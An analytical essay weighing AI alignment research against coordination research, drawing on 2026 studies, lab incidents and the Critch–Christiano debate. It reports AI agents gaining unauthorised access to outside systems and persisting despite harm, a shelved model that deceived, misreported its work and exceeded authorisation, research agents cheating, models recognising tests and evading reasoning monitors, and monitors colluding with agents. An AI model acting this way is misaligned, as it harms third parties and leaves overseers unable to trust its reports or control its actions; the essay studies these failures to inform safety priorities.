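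More recent estimates depend just as much on their conditions. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the world could get existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, but only with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Greenblatt's figure is therefore the risk that would remain after much more alignment research, while Dalrymple's assumes no benefit from further research. Transformer reports that Greenblatt told readers the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, extra alignment research is worth much more than the similar percentages suggest.

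### Critch's forecast after six years

Critch expected the neglect score for preference learning to fall from 1 in 2020 to 0 in 2030, and the score for interpretability to fall from 6 to 2. These scores measure progress relative to need, so spending is a poor way to check them. Spending on alignment would also be hard to measure, because training a chatbot on people's preferences is both alignment work and ordinary product development.

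Critch predicted that if a new way of training AI replaced reinforcement learning, methods for teaching it people's preferences, known as preference learning, would soon follow. This happened with language models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat, and that Tülu 3, an openly published training method, used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

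But a score of 0 would mean that the world needs no further progress, which looks too optimistic. *Sycophancy*, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, is still common enough that researchers use it as a test case. It is also the sort of fault we would expect if companies model consumers just well enough to please them, as Critch thought they would.

Interpretability is harder to judge. Companies do more of it than in 2020, and Anthropic used it to investigate why its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. But Critch counted a system as interpretable only if people could get an accurate explanation of its reasoning without extra engineering. In the most serious case, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity "weakly suggested" that the model's stated reasons might not match its internal state, which leaves one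 of the most important safety questions about a model largely unanswered. The forecast runs to 2030, but so far effort has grown more clearly than the ability to explain what a model is doing.

### Models trained on human writing

In 2019, prominent researchers were still debating whether anybody could teach AI human values. The leading systems learned by trial and error, and their training did not involve human values. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Language models instead start with huge amounts of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, told Transformer that such models now understand human values "fairly innately".

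Models learn from human writing how to apply words like "helpful" and "harmless" to new cases. This makes one part of alignment easier, because a developer can instruct a model in those words. But a model can classify an action as harmful and take it anyway. Later training also rewards models for completing tasks, which could teach them to ignore what they learned from human writing.

Garriga-Alonso is also optimistic because developers can learn from mistakes. New models cost so much and improve so smoothly that he doesn't expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. Researchers also create misaligned models, known as *model organisms*, to find out which remedies work. All of this helps only if mistakes remain visible and small enough to learn from.

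### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published the most direct test of whether alignment work could become cheap. They studied ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, AI agents did most of the research:

1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared summary.
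2. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. A separate program then tested the trained model for the failure and for loss of general ability.
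5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement.

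The agents found a working method for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

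This comparison is less impressive than it sounds. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human idea. The researchers also submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many would raise the score by luck alone, so they don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly through possible remedies, but it doesn't show that a person who could also run 150 experiments would do worse.

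The remedies for all ten failures also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The study's check on general ability was too coarse to reject declines of this size. Customers might notice them. A model that deceives people less but follows instructions less well also isn't clearly better aligned in the narrow sense.

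In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a much stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours. With the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, the stronger model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. If weaker models can do most of the alignment training for stronger ones, companies might be able to keep aligning their models as they improve. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

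Other work supports this. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already built an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tackled the less routine problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that existing tests can measure. They left out research whose results people can't easily check, such as finding information that a model has learned but doesn't include in its answers. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

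### Failures that the tests missed

Leike and Evan Hubinger, who both lead alignment teams at Anthropic, differ more in emphasis than in substance. Leike stresses that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would, but he is still very worried about future models.

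Both think the hardest test is still ahead. Leike told Transformer that researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. That may not last long. According to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, an Anthropic mathematician has announced that an unreleased Claude model helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. A model that can help find such a proof might also find ways around safeguards its developers haven't thought of.

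In 2026, less capable agents from several companies had already gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents and no others as serious. The instructions in those tests had wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they persisted when this could cause harm.

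Only four incidents turned up in 481 million transcripts because the situation that led to them was rare. When Anthropic simulated that situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The improvement supports the optimists' claim that companies learn from mistakes. But Anthropic's audits before release had not found misalignment this severe, and the harm fell on outsiders, which is the kind of harm that customers' complaints are least likely to reveal.

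The incidents are weaker evidence for the fear that AI will pursue goals nobody gave it. Anthropic found that its models kept to their assigned exercises and didn't try to hide what they had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its commercial products have safeguards that the tests lacked. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

### The model that OpenAI held back

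OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them.

An optimist can say that the system worked, because OpenAI found the problem before its customers did and gave up a launch date despite fierce competition with Anthropic. A company that expects to lose business over an unreliable agent has good reason to do both.

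A pessimist can reply that OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to build an obedient model, yet it built one that was more capable and less obedient than the last. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* suggests how this could happen. GPT-6.1 was better at avoiding "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Customers dislike agents that give up, so the demand for persistence may conflict with the demand for obedience.

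The decision is also weak evidence of what commercial incentives achieve on their own, because OpenAI was under public scrutiny after its agents' break-ins and had already paused some training. Outside pressure, which is a form of extra help, may have been decisive.

OpenAI released a replacement for GPT-6.1, called GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and its test results support a mixed verdict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's own safety report, which rates the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Dishonest reporting was one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI therefore seems to have fixed much of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 without making the new model better aligned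 than GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its scores may make it look better aligned than it is. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground, because scores have stayed level while the tests have become more misleading. That is plausible, though keeping alignment steady while capabilities rise is still an achievement. Only seven weeks passed between the shelving and the new release, and a company willing to wait that long might not wait years for the solution to a harder problem.

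Staff inside the companies also disagree. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report, based on conversations with over two dozen people, that describes researchers and executives as divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. HotNews.ro adds that some researchers think they can eventually solve the technical problems, while others want their employers to permanently stop training ever-smarter models. An internal review at Anthropic had found problems in over 10% of one model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat. A model trained in an environment that rewards cheating can learn to cheat, even if the company has good intentions.

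David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk. This is only one person's testimony, but he was complaining about more ordinary dangers, which commercial incentives ought to handle best.

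### If AI does the research

Automation could make human alignment researchers less valuable. Chen and colleagues paid human participants $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs did about equally well. One more person proposing remedies may add very little when researchers can already measure the failure.

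The same change could make other human work more valuable. Suppose an alignment project takes 80 hours of devising and testing remedies and 20 hours of checking whether the best one really works. Halving the checking time would shorten the project by 10%. If agents do the devising and testing ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, and halving the checking time shortens it by 36%.

Checking is also the task on which the agents are least trustworthy. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none produced a method that the study reported. But the cheating monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it could share their blind spots. It also relied partly on reading their written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests,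 so such monitoring may become less reliable.

Agents also can't work on a failure that nobody has found a way to measure. Once a researcher designs a good test for one, agents can now try to improve the results, and they might have a promising remedy two days later. This should make discovering failures more valuable than it was when each remedy took months of human work. Progress will be slower on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment will also take days.

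Companies will pay for some of this checking, since a research agent that cheats wastes their money too. They have less reason to look hard for failures that customers would never notice, and outsiders may doubt a company's evaluation of its own product. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Outside researchers who can do these evaluations may be harder to replace than those who can develop another fix for sycophancy.

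## Would aligned AI systems solve the coordination problems?

Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, the owners would still want different things. Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether existing institutions could handle these conflicts with the help of aligned AI. If institutions could, much of the research on coordination would add little to what alignment would already provide.

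### Institutions that use AI as they use people

In his comments on Critch's 2020 post, Christiano began with the premise that people already know how to act in groups. A method for aligning an AI system with one person should also work for an organisation, so companies and governments could give AI the work their staff do now. AI systems could also represent individuals within markets and democracies. For example, a small shareholder who does not read the annual report could have a system that reads it and votes as she would want.

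The remaining work is mostly ordinary institutional reform, such as rewriting company law for boards that take advice from AI. Christiano doubted that this was a job for computer scientists, and he asked Critch which risks technical research could still reduce in a world with aligned AI.

Critch answered that giving everyone stronger agents wouldn't make society safer unless outsiders could see that the agents were treating them fairly. A loyal system might redesign itself to be more transparent once it noticed that its owner would benefit from other people's trust, but Critch preferred to build in transparency from the start.

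### Failures without a single culprit

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. The main one, the *Production Web*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers. It soon manages staff directly, and businesses that don't use it fall behind.
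2. Heavily automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. Software and robots replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
3. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they harm consumers. They also stop using ordinary banks, which leaves auditors with little to examine.
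4. People eventually realise that the companies aren't working to keep them alive. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

Other versions end the same way, but companies automate engineering before management, or banks automate to keep up and countries loosen their rules to attract business. In the fastest version, automated organisations are dealing with almost every major company within 150 days.

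Critch calls a pattern like this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that continues if someone drops out and doesn't depend on who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. A person who wanders off will catch up, and anyone can walk in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, if competition drives automation, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little because a competitor will take its place.

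In a second story, *Flash War*, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and promise to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting officials in charge of the decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system's information is wrong. Critch grants that more reliable detection would make this war less likely, which favours robustness research, an area he had scored 1 out of 10. But the countries would still be threatening each other with annihilation.

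### Were the systems in the stories aligned?

Christiano and Kosoy thought the Production Web was a story about misaligned AI. Shareholders need air, so an AI chief executive that served them would warn them about the oxygen and work as hard to secure it as to build factories. Christiano couldn't see why companies would maximise production if none of the people or systems running them had that goal.

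Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip most of them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the checks, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, perhaps because of competition law.

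Christiano saw a standard example of misalignment in a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants. He seems right. If the system stayed aligned without the checks, the boards could safely skip them. Critch accepted that easier alignment would make skipping the checks less tempting, but he thought an extra researcher would do more good by helping companies reach the agreement. Either remedy could prevent the disaster, so the story alone doesn't show that coordination research deserves priority.

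Christiano also doubted that competition would squeeze out human values quickly. Suppose that the average owner reinvests 99% of her income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the loss is even smaller:

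$$\frac{10{,}000^{95/99}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.69$$

The owner would keep about 69% of the original share. Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a country that cared less about people might gain a lead that its rivals felt forced to match. The calculation also assumes that nobody takes the owner's property by force. Christiano thought war and insecure property rights were the most obvious ways for competition to do harm, and he wanted people to discuss treaties that could prevent this.

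Another commenter pointed out that the United States, its main allies and China account for roughly 40% of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry, and that their governments could force companies to slow down. The commenter argued that aligned AI advisers would warn these governments that the race was about to kill them. Critch nonetheless put the chance that two or more cultures would race one another to extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power. The commenter thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, even with several countries involved.

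Someone else suggested a version of Flash War in which the AI systems are honest but bad at bargaining. Governments trust the systems because they perform well at other tasks, and the systems recommend a threat that they believe will keep the peace. They are aligned in the narrow sense, because they are trying to do what their users want. The first commenter doubted that governments would irreversibly hand their weapons to systems so bad at predicting war. Whether this could happen depends partly on how evenly AI's skills develop, which researchers can test.

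### Three outcomes and a formula

Kosoy wasn't convinced that coordination should be the main focus. She said the answer depends on how much progress alignment and coordination would each make by default, how difficult each is (including whether progress on coordination has to wait for progress on alignment), and how bad life would be for everyone else if AI served only a few people. AI that serves only a few is the middle of her three outcomes, between AI that serves nobody and AI that serves society as a whole.

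Kosoy didn't put numbers on these outcomes. The following formula, constructed here as an illustration, does. Let $a$ be the chance that alignment succeeds, $s$ the chance that coordination then succeeds too, and $v$ the value of the middle outcome. AI that serves society is worth 1, and AI that serves nobody is worth 0. The expected value is then

$$E = a\,[\,s + (1-s)v\,],$$

and the value of a small gain in each chance is

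$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a} = s + (1-s)v, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial s} = a(1-v).$$

| $a$ | $s$ | $v$ | Value of a small gain in $a$ | Value of the same gain in $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

In the first row, coordination is worth slightly more than alignment. If rule by a few would be fairly decent, as in the second row, alignment is worth three times as much as coordination, because failing to coordinate does less harm. If alignment will probably succeed anyway, as in the third row, coordination is worth much more. With the first row's chances, the order changes when $v$ is about 0.23, so a small disagreement about how good life would be under a ruling minority can reverse the ranking.

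Kosoy could also imagine cases in which rule by a few was worse than misaligned AI, which would make $v$ negative. If $v$ is −0.5 and the chances are those in the first row, a gain in $s$ is worth 0.9 and a gain in $a$ is worth −0.05. Progress on alignment would then do slight harm, because the aligned AI would probably serve a few rulers.

This is the S × F model with the quality of surviving futures split into two outcomes, provided the middle outcome is good enough to count as survival. It also shows the value of making the middle outcome less bad, for example through legal rights that a ruling group couldn't easily cancel. In the first row, a small gain in $v$ is worth $a(1-s) = 0.42$ times its size, almost as much as the same gain in $a$.

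The formula compares gains in percentage points and doesn't account for how many researchers each gain takes. If gaining a point of $s$ took three times as many people as gaining a point of $a$, alignment would be the better choice in every row. Each point might also take more additional people in a crowded field than in a neglected one.

The formula also leaves out any effect that progress on one problem has on the other, and even a small effect can change the order. Suppose every point gained on $a$ also adds a tenth of a point to $s$, because aligned AI helps institutions work better. In the first row, the value of a gain in $a$ rises to 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.48, or about 0.49, which puts alignment ahead. Christiano expects aligned AI to help in this way. But coordination research could also raise $a$, for instance by helping companies agree to allow more time for testing.

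Kosoy thought the right kind of coordination research depends on how expensive powerful AI is. If one project pulled so far ahead that a single system dominated, that system would have to be democratic by design or have very strict controls on who could use it. If everyone could afford a powerful system, the main technical problem would be getting the systems to cooperate. Between these extremes, she expected companies and governments to use their capital to gain power until the rest of the population became irrelevant, unless regulation spread control over AI more widely. The present looks most like this middle case, since a few companies sell the most capable systems to millions of customers.

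### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to expect a low $s$ even if AI follows instructions. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence as customers.

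States face similar changes. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live off oil revenue and can ignore the public. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, but a government with automated forces wouldn't have to worry about that. In culture, ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation.

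Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to protect people from another can backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, at the same time as the state stops depending on them. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and none of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone.

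The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that some people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. The essay therefore expects extreme inequality rather than the disempowerment of everybody. The dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful advisers and strong reasons to keep control. The essay's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

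This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it is less reassuring for people who don't own AI companies. If a few hundred people kept control and eight billion lost it, the value of the middle outcome would depend on how those few hundred behaved. The objection matters more for choosing remedies. Measuring how many decisions companies have handed to AI would not reveal a small group of owners who were still in charge. Limits on what any one group may own or command would restrict such owners directly.

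The essay also suggests leaving the problem until later, since people will have time to understand a gradual change and will have AI to help them respond. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about lobbying, though, waiting could make a solution easier to design but harder to pass into law. Some preparation takes little effort, and an economist could start on it now. For example, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

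The essay's most convincing version of the threat turned out stronger than expected. In that version, around 20 companies build advanced AI, and many customers choose systems that play down long-term dangers, because warnings are unpleasant and seem like an attack on how they live. Companies sell people the systems they ask for, and humanity's share of resources shrinks. Truthful AI remains available, but fewer and fewer people want it. Whether these systems count as aligned depends on whether alignment means doing what users ask or what they would want on reflection. If it means doing what users ask, better alignment wouldn't help.

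Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People organise and resist when they dislike what is happening. They also act on what they expect. For example, a false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it by making customers withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. This makes a quiet slide into irrelevance less likely, though a society fighting over AI might also find it harder to agree on rules. His argument is a reason to involve sociologists and historians in coordination research, which supports Christiano's doubt that it is mainly a job for computer scientists.

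### How AI agents behave in groups

Some of the work does need computer scientists. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars both swerve toward the same side of the road.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when fishing companies' agents empty a lake that all of them need.
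- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when several landlords' pricing agents keep rents high.

Aligning AI systems with their owners doesn't prevent conflict between the systems, because the owners' interests may differ. It could make collusion worse, because the owners may benefit from it, as landlords would from higher rents. Hammond and colleagues also criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact with one another. They recommend testing how well agents cooperate, whether groups gain dangerous abilities that no member has alone, and whether such tests predict what happens in real use.

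Several experiments from 2026 put language models into *social dilemmas*, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), four models played on three kinds of network, one with mostly local links, one with a few heavily connected hubs, and one with random links. When the models played together, Mistral's cooperation rate was between 0.94 and 1.00, while Phi3's was between 0.28 and 0.37. Gemma3's ranged from 0.44 on the local network to 0.81 on the random one.

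The result for Gemma3 fits Critch's view that the structure of a group matters as well as its members. But these are small models in simple games, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's best systems. A high cooperation rate also isn't always good for an agent's owner, because an agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit. Mistral shared a network with Phi3, which could have exploited it.

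A good agent should adapt to the situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies this with a game designed to model decisions about climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Suppose six players start with 40 units each and must contribute 120 in total, or everyone risks losing whatever they have left. If each pays 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep only 4 when the risk of loss is 90%, but 36 when it is 10%. The group should therefore pay in the first case but not in the second. An agent that contributes the same amount in both cases is following a habit. As the title indicates, the agents in the study cooperated without adapting much to their circumstances.

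The size of the stakes can affect how AI agents behave even when it shouldn't. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each model played ten rounds of the *prisoner's dilemma* against a copy of itself. In this game, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The study used ten payoff scales and five languages, and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the best strategy for a player who only wants the highest expected score. If the scale changes an agent's behaviour anyway, a test with small sums may not predict how the agent will behave with large ones.

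Remembering more of the past can also erode AI agents' intention to cooperate, according to *The Memory Curse* (2026). The study tested seven models, with two or three copies of the same model repeatedly playing one of four games. The researchers told the agents to aim for long-term rewards, and each round had up to a 99% chance of being followed by another.

That is surprising, because memory lets players punish betrayal. Suppose two players get 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. With a 99% chance of continuing after each round, the game lasts 100 rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth about 300 to each player. If the other player never cooperates again after a betrayal, betraying in the first round is worth only about 104, made up of 5 in that round and 1 in each of about 99 more. An agent that lets cooperation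 break down therefore loses a lot of reward for its owner, even though it has been told to maximise long-term rewards.

This supports the suggestion that an AI system could try to serve its user and still bargain badly. But this is a smaller problem for the ranking than it looks, because companies can train systems to play such games better once someone has measured the failure. Automated researchers might find the remedy, as they did for sycophancy. Failures that appear only among thousands of agents from competing companies will be harder to measure, and no single company has much reason to pay for the tests.

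### Treaties and collusion

Aligned systems could help people reach agreements. Christiano mentioned AI that drafts them, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few leaders with truthful advisers should find it easy to cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly. Kosoy thought that even AI systems that started out bad at cooperating could design better successors, and would have an incentive to become cooperative if others might do the same. Two governments could also have their systems jointly build a third, whose main job would be to enforce their treaty.

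Repeated dealings don't help much if one betrayal can end the game. Suppose that the two players in the last example are countries and that cooperating means holding back on dangerous AI research. If a country that breaks the agreement gains a permanent lead and earns 5 in every later round, betrayal is worth about 500 and cooperation only 300. Truthful advisers would then tell each government that cheating pays. If inspectors can catch a cheat before it gets ahead, the cheat goes back to earning 104. With a probability $p$ of being caught, cheating is worth less than cooperating when

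$$104p + 500(1-p) < 300,$$

so inspectors have to catch slightly more than half of all cheats. Alignment makes the advice honest, but it doesn't create the inspectors. Treaty verification is therefore still worth working on if alignment goes well.

AI systems' ability to cooperate can also harm people. Critch worried about this even for his favorite kind of multi-agent research, which teaches separately trained systems to avoid destructive conflicts. Systems that cooperate faster and better with one another than with people might gradually leave people out. Kosoy made a related point that if alignment is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating.

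Collusion could also defeat safety measures, because developers increasingly use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues list collusion between such systems as a danger. A monitor that cooperates with the agent it is supposed to report is worse than no monitor, because people will assume that nothing is wrong when it reports nothing. The break-ins of 2026 also show that an agent can do harm without a plan against humanity, so a group of agents that are good at helping one another finish a task might do a lot more harm.

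In the formula, this danger means that progress on $s$ could lower $a$. If each point gained on $s$ lowered $a$ by a tenth of a point, the first-row value of a gain in $s$ would fall from 0.48 to about 0.44, which would cancel coordination's lead over alignment. Some coordination research carries much less of this risk. Methods that let people inspect the agreements between AI systems make collusion harder, while training AI systems to cooperate with any partner could make it easier.

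## Does alignment research bring deployment forward, and is that good?

Alignment research might bring deployment forward and leave less time for treaties and inspections, which are slow to arrange. Critch thinks progress on robustness mostly gets systems released sooner and does little to make them more reliable at release. He takes a similar view of preference learning and alignment.

His claim is milder than it sounds. He told Christiano that he only doubted robustness research does much for humanity's long-term fate, and that he wasn't asking people to fear it for shortening timelines. Still, an earlier release could do real harm if governments need the lost time to agree on rules. It would also bring the benefits of AI sooner, and a ranking that includes beneficial use has to count that.

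### Two models of release

Critch and Christiano disagree about how a company decides that a system is ready. Critch treats reliability as roughly the only criterion. Christiano thinks companies weigh several qualities together, so they might sell a very capable system with more faults than they would accept in a less capable one.

In Critch's model, a company releases its system when reliability reaches a set level. To take invented numbers, if that level is 90 and reliability starts at 70 and grows by 5 points a year, the company releases the system after four years. If outside researchers add 5 points at the start, the company releases it after three years, and its reliability at release is still 90.

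In Christiano's model, the company releases the system when reliability and capability add up to 150. Reliability again starts at 70 and grows by 5 a year, while capability starts at 50 and grows by 10. The total starts at 120 and grows by 15 a year, so the company releases the system after two years. With the same 5-point gain, the total has to grow by 25 points instead of 30, which takes about 1.7 years.

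| Model | Research gain | Years to release | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | None | 4 | 90 |
| Critch | 5 points | 3 | 90 |
| Christiano | None | 2 | 80 |
| Christiano | 5 points | 1.7 | 83 |

Critch's model is a special case of Christiano's. Let $g$ be the research gain, $r$ and $c$ the yearly growth of reliability and capability, and $w$ the weight that the company gives a point of capability compared with a point of reliability. Then

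$$\text{extra reliability at release} = g \times \frac{wc}{r + wc}.$$

Two-thirds of the gain remains as extra reliability if capability and reliability have equal weight, and none remains if capability has no weight. Critch called reliability a "strongly dominant" factor, so he might accept a capability weight $w$ of about 0.1, which would leave a sixth of the gain and bring release forward by ten months.

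Both models assume that customers notice reliability. Suppose researchers find a way to stop an agent from breaking into other firms' servers. If no customer would have refused to buy the agent because of the break-ins, the fix doesn't bring release forward, and the other firms get the whole benefit. A test that exposes a hidden fault can even delay a release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Critch's argument is therefore strongest for research that makes products easier to sell.

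*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises a worse possibility, that alignment research could increase the danger by prompting a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. It estimates that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent in return for superintelligent AI, but that selfish people who value their own survival would accept more. Suppose a company's owner would take a 10% risk of disaster, while the world should take no more than 3%. The owner does not release a system with a 15% risk. Then researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8%, and the owner releases the system, raising the danger to everyone from zero to 8%. If a more reckless competitor would have released a system with the 15% risk anyway, the same technique reduces the danger from 15% to 8%.

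### When better methods raise the standard

So far the company's release standard has stayed the same. But, as Nisan argued, better alignment methods can give regulators grounds to raise it.

In Critch's model, suppose lawmakers respond to the 5-point gain by requiring a reliability of 95 instead of 90. The system starts at 75 and takes four years to reach 95. It is released at the same time as it would have been without the research, but is 5 points more reliable. A legal minimum of 85 would have the same effect in Christiano's model, with release after two years and the full 5-point gain preserved.

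Critch ought to find this argument appealing, since it closely resembles his own case for fairness and interpretability research. But the argument depends on lawmakers acting before the release. If they take five years to pass a law, the system goes on sale first in both models.

### What a year's delay costs

The moral value of an earlier release depends largely on whose welfare counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each year humanity delays settling other stars, it wastes energy that could have supported enormous numbers of lives. Yet he concluded that someone who wants to maximize total happiness should put safety far ahead of speed. The resources will last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny share of what extinction would lose. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

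If a good future would last a billion years, 10 million years is 1% of it, and one year is a billionth. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

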